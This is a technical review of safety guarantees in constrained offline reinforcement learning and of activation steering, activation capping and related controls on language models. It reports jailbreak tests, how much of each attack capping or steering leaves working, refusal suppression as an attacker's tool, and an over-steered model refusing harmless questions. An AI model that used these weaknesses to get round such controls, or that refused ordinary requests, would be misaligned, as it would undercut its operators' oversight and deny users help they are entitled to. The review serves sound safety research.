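The obvious response is to add a second target. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning define a function that assigns a cost to unsafe steps, then look for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost at or below a limit b. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which Zuxin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes targets for both reward and cost. *CORMA* (2026) describes how the program subtracts each reward and each cost from its target as the run proceeds. The method is attractive because one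 trained network can be used with many limits. The operator typically sets the reward target to the highest reward in the data and the cost target to the limit.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared cost limits with actual costs and found errors in both directions. With a limit of 20, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper incurred an average cost of only 2.4 and gave up a good deal of reward it could have earned within the limit. In Ant-Circle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in circles and incurs a cost for leaving a permitted area. A limit of 20 produced an average cost of 44.6, and raising the limit to 40 lowered the same network's average cost to 31.6.

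Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the training loss, which teaches the network to match both the reward and the cost it is given. The operator instead wants as much reward as possible and any cost below the limit. The paper also extends the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to pairs of targets, so α becomes the share of runs that had both the requested reward and the requested cost. If a tenth of runs have the reward, a tenth have the cost and the two are independent, α is 1%, which made the limit useless in the 10-step example. High reward and low cost usually conflict, so the real figure is likely to be lower.

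As printed, their inequality for cost limits how far the actual cost can fall below its target. That kind of limit is useful for reward, where the failure is falling short, but safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above its target. Wachi and colleagues prove a version that limits errors in both directions.

### Calibrating the targets

If a policy's outcomes consistently differ from its targets, we can adjust the targets to compensate. Wachi and colleagues do this for a trained Constrained Decision Transformer. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), keeps the network fixed and searches for the pair of reward and safety targets that produces the highest reward within the safety limit.

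The search only makes sense if actual results vary with the targets in a way that a few measurements can reveal. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for a pair of targets z and a dataset of n runs,

actual returns = z + (H²/√n) F(z) + a remainder,

where F is a random curve drawn from a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over curves, and under suitable conditions the curves here are smooth, so that similar targets have similar errors. After a few measurements, it supplies an estimate and a standard deviation for every point that nobody has measured. The remainder consists of a bias and a term that vanishes faster than 1/√n.

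The theorem assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic and that the requested pair occurs in the data with positive density, which must be bounded and vary little between neighbouring targets. It also assumes that the network can come close to the ideal conditional policy and that its training satisfies the usual regularity conditions of large-sample statistics. The bias still contains a term for the amount of luck divided by the coverage of the requested pair, and collecting more runs doesn't remove this term.

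PLS starts from a pair of targets that the operator already knows to be safe. It runs the policy for 20 episodes, measures the average reward and cost, and updates a Gaussian process for each of the two. For every candidate pair, it then adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated cost, and it tries only pairs for which this pessimistic estimate is within the limit (the safe set). At first it picks the pairs with the most uncertain estimates, to enlarge the safe set. Once the uncertainty is small enough, it looks for the highest reward inside that set. The multiple depends on the number of candidates and on Δ, the failure probability that the operator will accept. For 100 candidates and Δ = 5%, it is about 4.0 at the first measurement and 5.0 at the tenth.

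The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair PLS tries has an expected total cost of at most b. This covers the whole search at once and the operation afterwards, which is more than most guarantees in this field cover. Training adds no risk because the network learns from recordings without acting.

The theorem requires a safe starting pair of targets, costs that follow the assumed Gaussian process, normally distributed measurement errors, and a known limit L on how fast the cost can change as the targets change. Wachi and colleagues consider the starting pair easy to find because the operator can set both the reward and cost targets low. But in their Ant-Circle results, lowering only the cost target raised the cost, so low targets may not always be safe. A second theorem shows that PLS finds nearly the best targets after enough measurements, but the quality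 of the network still limits how good the resulting policy can be.

The experiments compared PLS with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. PLS kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks, whether the limit was 20 or 40, while each of the other methods exceeded the limit on at least one task. In Ant-Circle with the limit of 20, calibration lowered the average cost from 44.6 to 15.4, and reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale set by the best and worst recorded runs. Calibration also corrected excessive caution in Hopper, where cost rose from 2.4 to 8.4, still well inside the limit, and reward rose from 0.68 to 0.83.

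These results are good evidence that calibration works, but they don't quite test the theorem, because Wachi and colleagues followed earlier practice and set L to zero. That value would be correct only if changing the targets never changed the cost. They report that PLS met the limit in most of its deployments during the search and recovered quickly when it didn't, and they acknowledge that a small number of unsafe deployments may occur.

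### Better aim since 2025

Calibration can help when a policy responds to the requested return but delivers a different one, but it can do little when the policy doesn't respond to the request. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) requested returns across the whole range of nine datasets of simulated robots and measured the typical gap between request and result, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Decision Transformer missed by 21.4 points on average. On the tasks with a running robot called HalfCheetah, existing models hardly responded to the target at all. QT, which pushes actions towards high estimated value, earned far more reward than Decision Transformer but missed its targets by more, at 34.2 points.

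Yang and Zhang add a penalty during training whenever a higher target leads the network to an action with a lower estimated value. The penalty cut the average gap to 9.0 points, and to 1.2 on one HalfCheetah dataset. It enforces only the order of the results, so their accuracy still depends on the data. On another HalfCheetah dataset, the gap was 17.8.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, remove the need to guess a target by setting it, at each state, to the highest return that any recorded run earned from that state onwards. This lets a policy join the good opening of one run to the good ending of another, which ordinary return conditioning can't do in general. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as ordinary policies whose targets are reduced by each reward as it is earned. But the advantage depends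 on recorded successes being repeatable. In the lottery, the highest recorded return is 1, so this policy would gamble too, and would do worse than an ordinary policy given a target of 0.9.

Several groups have worked on the asymmetry between reward and cost. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses poor coverage by discarding the unsafe runs and adjusting the cost labels of the rest so that all of them equal the limit. Suppose the limit is 20, and 1% of recorded runs cost exactly 20 while another 59% cost less. Under the usual labels, a request for 20 draws on only that 1%. After relabelling, it draws on 60%, and the label means "at most 20", which is what the operator wanted. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same distinction into a model that generates whole trajectories. The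 cost limit rules out some trajectories, while reward only makes some of the remaining ones more likely. An exact sampler would never exceed the limit, but a trained model only approximates one, so it may.

Bai and colleagues keep both targets and change the training. They give more weight to runs with high reward and low cost, and add a penalty that grows when the policy's estimated cost exceeds a reference level. Average cost exceeded the limit on 5 of 34 tasks, compared with 11 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. On one of those five, a car driving in circles, cost rose from 1.78 to 2.14 times the limit. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check when the policy chooses an action. The check uses learned estimates of reward and cost to rule out actions whose predicted cost is too high, then selects the remaining action with the highest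 predicted reward. It is only as reliable as the cost estimate, which is learned from the same recordings as the policy.

### What one cost number leaves out

PLS has the most complete guarantee of these methods, which covers the expected total of a single cost function. A policy can meet a limit on that total and still have very bad runs. In one of the tasks, a robot runs for 200 steps and can incur a cost of up to 1 at each. A policy that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth exactly meets an average limit of 20. Because cost is capped at 1 per step, a catastrophic step can also add no more to the total than a step at slightly excessive speed.

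Harms outside the cost function don't add to the cost. In the running tasks, the robot incurs cost only for leaving its corridor or exceeding a speed limit, so it could trample something inside the corridor while under the limit and still incur zero cost. Only the general bound applies to such harms. In a deterministic environment, the runs of an ideal return-conditioned policy follow the conditional distribution exactly, so the harm's rate is at most its recorded rate divided by α. If the harm occurred in one recorded run in 10,000 and one run in 1,000 matched the targets, the policy could cause it in up to 10% of its runs.

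Operators can add more cost functions. The theorem of Wachi and colleagues about actual and requested returns allows any number of objectives, and *CORMA* is designed for several constraints at once. But every extra target lowers the share of runs that match all of them and enlarges the search. With twenty settings for each target, PLS chooses among 400 combinations for one reward and one cost, and 3.2 million for one reward and four costs. For each new cost, someone must also have thought of the harm, written a function that detects it and recorded its value in every training run.

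## What can be guaranteed by changing a network's internal activations?

With activation steering, an operator can control a behaviour that nobody labelled in the training data, using only some examples of the behaviour and access to the network's activations. The bound from conditional probability doesn't cover steered states, so any guarantee has to come from working out how adding a vector at one layer changes the probabilities of the output words.

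### How to make a steering direction

Suppose the company wants its support assistant to be more polite, and makes a steering direction v by subtracting the average activation for rude replies from the average for polite ones. Real activations have thousands of components, but this example uses two. If the polite replies average (3, 2) and the rude ones (0, 1), v is (3, 1). At a strength of α = 0.5, steering adds 0.5v to an activation of (1, 1), and the later layers receive the result, (2.5, 1.5).

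Averaging cancels features that vary at random within each set but keeps every feature that differs consistently between the sets. If the second component tracks reply length, and the polite replies in the archive are longer, steering along v will make replies longer too. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues took differences between opposing prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many examples in 2024 to get a more stable direction. Some later methods use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the contrasting activations vary most.

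Whether steering works can depend on the choice of examples. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, tried to make a model without safety training refuse harmful requests. Contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones didn't work, because the model agreed to both, so they contrasted good and bad answers to harmful requests instead. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports that the best steering directions came from activations recorded when a model was about to produce the behaviour. The presence of the behaviour in the text didn't explain which directions worked.

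Engineers usually find the steering strength α by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). Too little has no useful effect, and too much degrades the output. Bigelow and colleagues say it is unclear exactly why steering works.

### A floor under the chosen behaviour

Wolf and colleagues nevertheless prove two theorems about it. In the first, a scoring function gives each answer +1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is misaligned, for whatever behaviour the operator has chosen. B is the average score on a given prompt, so the chance of an aligned answer is (1 + B)/2. With B₀ for the average score without steering and r for the steering strength, the theorem states that

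B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh(B₀)).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse. The constant λ converts the steering strength into the size of the resulting change at the network's last layer, and Δ measures how cleanly that change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. The formula's value is B₀ at r = 0 and approaches 1 as r grows.

If the model gives an aligned answer to a prompt 25% of the time, then B₀ = −0.5. With Δλ = 1 and arctanh(−0.5) ≈ −0.55, the floor at r = 1 is tanh(0.45) = 0.42, so the chance of an aligned answer is at least about 71%. At r = 2, the floor is tanh(1.45) = 0.90, and the chance is at least about 95%.

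Those figures follow the theorem as stated, but the proof supports only half as much steering. A network gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. If steering raises every aligned word's logit by at least Δλr more than any misaligned word's, the odds of an aligned answer grow by a factor of at least e^(Δλr). At r = 1, odds of 1 to 3 then become about 0.9 to 1, a chance of 48%. This matches the last line of the proof, which has Δλr/2 where the theorem's formula has Δλr. With Δλr/2, the guaranteed chance is 71% at r = 2 and doesn't reach 95% until r = 4.

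With either version, enough steering brings the floor as close to 1 as the operator likes, even if an attacker wrote the prompt. Wolf and colleagues see this as an advantage over aligning a model with prompts, because their earlier work showed that an attacker can always undo that kind of alignment. The steering may need to be strong. If an attack leaves a 1% chance of an aligned answer and the operator wants 99%, the odds must rise by a factor of 9,801, so Δλr must reach about 9.2.

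The assumptions become doubtful at such strengths. One assumption is that the change at the last layer grows in proportion to r, but Wolf and colleagues confirmed this only for small r. Llama 2, the model family they tested, rescales its final activations to a roughly fixed size before it computes the logits, so the change can't grow without limit.

The more demanding assumption is linear separability. For a given prompt, steering must favour every aligned word over every misaligned word by the margin Δ, and it must do so at every word of a longer answer. Wolf and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, using three harmful instructions for each. They took the 40 most likely words with steering and the 40 most likely without it, and found that the centres of the two groups moved apart as r increased. This is weak support because the theorem depends on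 the smallest gap between any aligned word and any misaligned one, and the gap between averages can be large even when some pairs are in the wrong order. They also chose the words by whether steering had made them likely, which builds some of the separation into the test.

Wolf and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect separation, in which steering may favour some misaligned words as long as those words have little probability before steering. Suppose they start with a thousandth of the aligned words' probability, and their logits can gain at most 1 on the aligned words' logits per unit of r. The floor then drops by 0.1 and holds only up to r = 3.9, because beyond that the favoured misaligned words could become too likely. With any imperfection in separation, the guarantee therefore no longer covers every attack.

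Wolf and colleagues measured how often the models complied with 100 harmful instructions and agreed with 100 racist statements. They steered the model without safety training towards good behaviour and the safety-trained one towards bad behaviour. In each case the average score followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse its sign. But they chose Δλ to fit these same curves, and the fitted values, from 0.5 to 3, were well above the 0.1 to 0.3 they had estimated from the separation of words. The experiments therefore support the shape of the effect, but they don't establish a minimum effect that an operator could rely on for a new prompt.

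### A ceiling on helpfulness

The second theorem of Wolf and colleagues concerns questions that have nothing to do with the steered behaviour, such as a question about genetics put to a model steered against racism. If P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, then with steering

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × k × (1 + (cr)²/2)].

Here c combines the constants that determine how much noise steering adds, and k, between 0 and 1, allows for slack in the bound. With P₀ = 0.8 and c = k = 0.5, the ceiling is 89% without steering, 88% at r = 1, 84% at r = 2 and 73% at r = 4. Each doubling of the steering strength r roughly quadruples the drop from the unsteered ceiling.

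The square comes from assuming that, on an unrelated question, steering moves the logits of the most likely answers at random. If two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises the logit of one by x relative to the correct answer and lowers the other by x, their combined weight changes from 2 to e^x + e^(−x). For small x this is about 2 + x², because the linear terms cancel and the squared terms add. The combined weight rises by 13% at x = 0.5 and by 54% at x = 1.

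Wolf and colleagues had better evidence for this assumption than for separability. For each exam question in a set, they measured how steering shifted the logits of the ten most likely words relative to the correct answer. The shifts were approximately normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to r. On questions about international law, medical genetics and computer science, the probability of the correct answer also fell roughly along the curve the theorem predicts.

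The bound applies with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers, so with four options it covers only half the questions. It does not cover questions on which steering favours the correct answer more than all the other likely answers, or less than all of them. Under very strong steering, the model's average score on four-option questions falls to 25%, the same as guessing.

Wolf and colleagues recommend gentle steering because alignment improves in proportion to r, while helpfulness falls only in proportion to r². The second theorem gives an upper limit on helpfulness, so it proves that strong steering does damage, but only the experiments support the claim that weak steering does little. The random-noise assumption also excludes behaviours related to the steered one. If a direction for politeness also makes the model more likely to agree with the customer, steering will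 push agreement the same way every time, and the effect can grow in proportion to r even when r is small.

### Activation capping

Ordinary steering changes the activations on every prompt, including the many that need no correction. In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced activation capping, which acts only when activity along a direction falls below a threshold τ. At each word, the program replaces the activation h by

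h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩, the projection, measures how far h extends along v. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. An activation of (1, 3) has a projection of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 too low, so the program adds 2v and gets (2.2, 4.6). The new projection is exactly 5, and the part of the activation at right angles to v stays as it was. An activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so the program leaves it alone.

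Lu and colleagues used capping to keep language models in the character of a helpful assistant. They wrote five versions of instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in every role. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character. The researchers then averaged each model's activations for each role. They subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. In all three models, this axis lay close to the direction along which the roles differed most.

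To set the threshold τ, the researchers projected 912,000 responses, both ordinary and in character, onto the axis and tried several percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is also roughly the average for ordinary Assistant responses, so much ordinary activity probably falls below it, although Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers worked, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged.

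Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Each one told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Capping a single layer did little, so they capped eight adjacent layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary), with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the one that did best on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller against new attacks.

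They also replayed whole conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a new theory of machine consciousness, and their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. The capped model answered the same messages with appropriate caution and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

### An exact limit on activity and an uncertain effect on behaviour

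Capping guarantees that the projection at each capped layer is at least τ for every possible input. This follows from the formula and requires no assumption about the prompt, the training data or the attacker.

No such guarantee covers the model's behaviour. Before capping, these jailbreaks drew harmful responses from the three models 65% to 88% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves between a quarter and a third of the attacks working. The cap constrains one direction out of thousands, and the roughly ten layers after Qwen's last capped layer compute the answer from the whole activation.

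A role-playing experiment by Lu and colleagues illustrates why fixing the projection isn't enough. They had models answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then gave them a harmful request. Models complied more often when the projection during the first answer was lower, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. If both roles' projections fall below the threshold τ, capping raises both to exactly τ and doesn't change whatever distinguishes an angel from a demon.

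Harmful tendencies can also persist while a model remains in its Assistant character. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen 3 32B on invented documents about the people who use AI assistants. Some copies were trained on documents describing users who mostly exploit others, and the rest on documents describing users who mostly help others. In a game where the model could send money to another player, who could return some, the first group expected less back and sent people less money. These differences in belief and trust mostly remained after Kumar and colleagues capped drift along the Assistant Axis. The axis distinguishes an assistant from other characters, so a distrustful assistant can still have a high projection on it.

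A threshold also depends on the data used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, examined Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The model's average ordinary activity was above the threshold set with English data when it worked in English, but below it in each of the other 30 languages. An English cap would therefore alter normal activity in all 30, most strongly in those with the least text on the web. The direction transferred better than the threshold. On jailbreaks in nine languages, steering strongly towards the Assistant along the English axis reduced harmful answers about as much as steering along each language's own axis.

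### Using several directions, or one only when needed

If one direction can't separate safe activations from unsafe ones, an operator can constrain several. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) does this with a method called the Safety Polytope. The method uses examples labelled safe or unsafe to learn up to several dozen linear limits on features of the activations. Together, the limits enclose a safe region. When an activation falls outside it, the program looks for the smallest change that brings it back in. With a single limit, a formula like the one for capping would give the answer. With many limits, satisfying one can violate another, so the program takes a few steps of a numerical search and may stop before it satisfies all of them.

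Across nine kinds of attack, the Safety Polytope lowered the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral 8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen 2 1.5B. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. Under many of the attacks, however, Ministral produced incoherent text, which counts as a successful defence but would not help someone with a legitimate question. The learned region is only an estimate of what is safe, and it misclassified between 9% and 16% of test examples, depending on the model. The researchers acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory and that existing results on learning such regions rest on strong assumptions that are hard to check in practice.

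Another option is to apply a single direction selectively. Adding a refusal direction on every prompt makes a model refuse indiscriminately. One small model steered this way refused to name two countries that use the euro. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) adds a second vector, built from harmful and harmless prompts, as a switch. The program compares this vector with the model's activations as the model processes a prompt, and adds the refusal direction only if the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold. With this switch, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, but still answered about one in six. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

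The switch gives a guarantee that ordinary steering lacks. When it stays off, the program adds nothing, and the network behaves exactly as it did before. Steering can therefore raise the probability of any bad outcome, even one nobody has thought of, by at most the probability that the switch comes on. If the switch comes on for 2% of customers' messages, a harm that used to occur in 0.01% of replies can now occur in at most 2.01%. The same argument applies to activation capping, but it gives almost no protection there, because a cap with a threshold near the Assistant's own average probably acts somewhere in almost every reply. The cap can act at every word and at several layers.

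## How do behaviours outside the chosen axis change?

Steering without a switch has no general limit on its side effects, so an operator has to measure how it changes other behaviours. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier works on steering. Eight checked whether the model stayed fluent or kept its general abilities, and two checked behaviours closely related to the steered one. None checked whether those related behaviours held up when someone tried to manipulate the model.

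### Measuring 67 behaviours against each other

In August 2026, Ong, Sim and colleagues published the broadest measurements so far, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, conciseness and the detection of harmful intent, and measured how steering one changed the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They made each steering direction by subtracting averages, and kept it only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to change. That left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They still measured side effects on the behaviours they couldn't reliably steer.

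The results for each model form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For each row, Ong and colleagues steered that behaviour on 96 prompts from six sets: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, emotional messages, creative writing, and borderline harmful requests. They used five strengths, from negative to positive, over the widest range that didn't make the text degenerate, and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. There were about 128,000 answers per model.

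For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 ratings of a behaviour. The matrix entry is the average slope over the prompts, and the side effect is that slope multiplied by the width of the range of strengths. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average ratings for thoroughness are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 and the range is 4 wide, so the side effect is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

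With over 3,000 pairs of behaviours per model, an ordinary 5% significance test would produce more than 150 false alarms even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore used a stricter test that aims to keep false alarms below 5% of the effects it accepts. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The number varied a good deal by behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, it was 36 for initiative and nine for detecting harmful intent.

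The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range from strongly negative to strongly positive steering, so an operator who moves an unsteered model to one end should expect about half of that. Some effects were much larger. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards minimal answers cut its rating for giving examples by 0.92 points and its rating for initiative by 0.90. If the company steers its support assistant to be brief, the assistant may stop suggesting what the customer should try next.

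Several controls suggest that these effects are real. In a small check, random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first, at 0.93. The judge's agreement with people is less certain, because when one of the researchers rated 15 of the most important behaviours without seeing its scores, the two rankings met the preset standard of agreement on only four.

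### One pattern behind most of the side effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Steering many different behaviours makes the model either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative, deeper explanations and more step-by-step help. Ong and colleagues estimate that each matrix has fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after they shuffled its entries.

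Most of the pattern seems to come from steering itself, rather than from the judge giving long answers higher marks for everything. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the effects. In unsteered answers, which the same judge rated on the same behaviours, the leading pattern explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variation.

This lets an operator watch for one common kind of side effect instead of dozens, but it is less helpful for safety. Removing the main pattern left about half of the significant effects largely unchanged, and the safety-related behaviours fitted into the overall structure differently in Gemma and Qwen. A check that works for one model family may therefore miss changes in safety in another.

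### Why similar directions need not have similar effects

Measuring a whole matrix takes a lot of work, so researchers often compare steering directions instead. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The reasoning is that if the direction for politeness is nearly at right angles to the direction for refusal, steering towards politeness should leave refusal unchanged.

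The cosine similarity between directions A and B is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for how steering along A affects B and how steering along B affects A. The actual effects can differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

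Steering one behaviour can change another even when their steering vectors are at right angles, because the vector that produces a behaviour need not be the one a later layer uses to detect it. Suppose steering for thoroughness adds (1, 0) to the activation (x, y), and steering for uncertainty adds (0, 1). If a later layer computes thoroughness as x − 0.5y and uncertainty as 0.4x + y, steering for thoroughness raises uncertainty by 0.4, and steering for uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Someone who checked only the cosine between the two steering vectors, which is zero, would expect neither effect.

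But symmetry can't be the whole explanation. A perfect symmetric measure would get one sign right for each pair with opposite signs and both right for every other pair, or 87% to 91% of all signs. The measures that Ong and colleagues tried did far worse. Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit, and its best variant explained 23%. The best variant also differed between model families, and the only way to identify it was to measure the side effects first.

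Researchers disagree about whether a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction is a useful warning sign. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering could raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour, and attributes this to overlap with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no reliable relation between this overlap and the measured change in refusal, and conclude that a low cosine similarity is not evidence of safety. Both findings could be correct, because Ong and colleagues measured refusal on ordinary and borderline requests and did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

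### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict side effects from unsteered answers alone. Their method treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently, as the small example did. For each affected behaviour j, they fit a probe r_j, a linear formula that estimates the judge's rating from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering happens. If v_i is the steering direction for behaviour i, the forecast is

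predicted effect of i on j = ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩.

W carries the steering vector forward through the network, and the inner product gives the resulting change in the probe's estimate. In the example, W left the vector unchanged. If the layers in between instead turned (1, 0) into (0.5, −1), the same formula for uncertainty would give a forecast of 0.4 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.8. Steering for thoroughness would then reduce the disclosure of uncertainty, which we could not tell by comparing the original directions.

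The fit needed between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, far fewer than the 128,000 answers used for each matrix. The tests covered only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably, between 37 and 46 per model. The researchers then used the method to rank the side effects of each steering direction without using any measured side effects. Its rankings correlated with the measured rankings at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect method to between 0.83 and 0.91, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

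The forecast was more useful for predicting the direction of the largest effects. On the tenth of pairs with the strongest predictions, it correctly predicted whether steering would increase or decrease the behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. If the company gets a list of ten predicted side effects, it should expect two or three to go in the opposite direction. The list can help the company decide which side effects to test first, but it still needs to test them.

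The method was worse at predicting how large an effect would be. Size depended mostly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours change a lot whichever direction one steers. An operator who already has measurements for other directions can find the largest effects more accurately by averaging those measurements than by using the method. Replacing the prediction from W with the actual change in activations after steering helped only a little, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes.

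### Side effects among safety behaviours

The 67 behaviours mostly concern style and helpfulness. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that matter for safety, using 18 datasets that cover refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tried to suppress refusal and reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, one at a time. After each attempt, they measured the other behaviours.

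They call the unintended changes entanglement, and calculate it as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²),

where the average runs over the datasets that the steering did not target. If three such scores change by 0, +3 and −12 percentage points, the entanglement is √(153/3), or about 7 points. Squaring gives most weight to the largest change and stops gains and losses from cancelling. It also means that a high figure need not be bad, because an improvement counts as much as an equal decline.

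Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering agreement with the user, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, were the most vulnerable, and performance on them fell by 76% in the worst case. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Testing only with exam questions would not have revealed these drops.

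Suppressing refusal is what an attacker would do, so its side effects matter less to an operator with good intentions. Reducing hallucination is a more ordinary aim, but its side effects were hard to predict. Depending on the model, it shifted political answers by anything from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. The side effects also varied by method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, one method also made it contradict the text it had been given less often, while another made it do so more often.

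They hypothesise that models may pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so that pushing along one direction moves several concepts together, but their experiments don't test this. Their results show that a side effect depends on the combination of model, method and target, so a test of one combination is weak evidence about another.

### How steering compares with prompting

Side effects would matter less if every other way of controlling a model had them to the same degree. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods with a set of tests called SteerScope. Nineteen were forms of activation steering, two used prompts and two changed the model's weights. The researchers applied them to the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, mostly to bring one of 500 concepts into the answers.

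A language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers measured side effects with eleven metrics, including fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to harmful requests. They expressed each loss as a share of the metric's full range and averaged the eleven, so a side-effect score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of a metric's full range.

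Any form of activation steering that expressed the concepts more clearly than the better of the two prompting methods also had a higher side-effect score. The most effective form, Heyman and Vandeputte's A-PSR, is trained to imitate what prompts do inside the network. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, but also raised the side-effect score by 0.11 and 0.12. Simple methods that subtract averages generally did worse than those that learn the intervention by training.

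The ranking depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When they drew weights that favoured only a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger, so an operator who cares about one side effect might find a steering method that does better than a prompt. Steering also allows finer adjustment, and some methods reached levels of concept expression that the prompt did not.

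The task exaggerates some of the side effects. The training examples and prompts required the concept even where it was irrelevant to the question, so following them meant losing some relevance. But this was also true for prompting. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, scored from 0 to 2, the better prompt raised concept expression by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11, while A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48.

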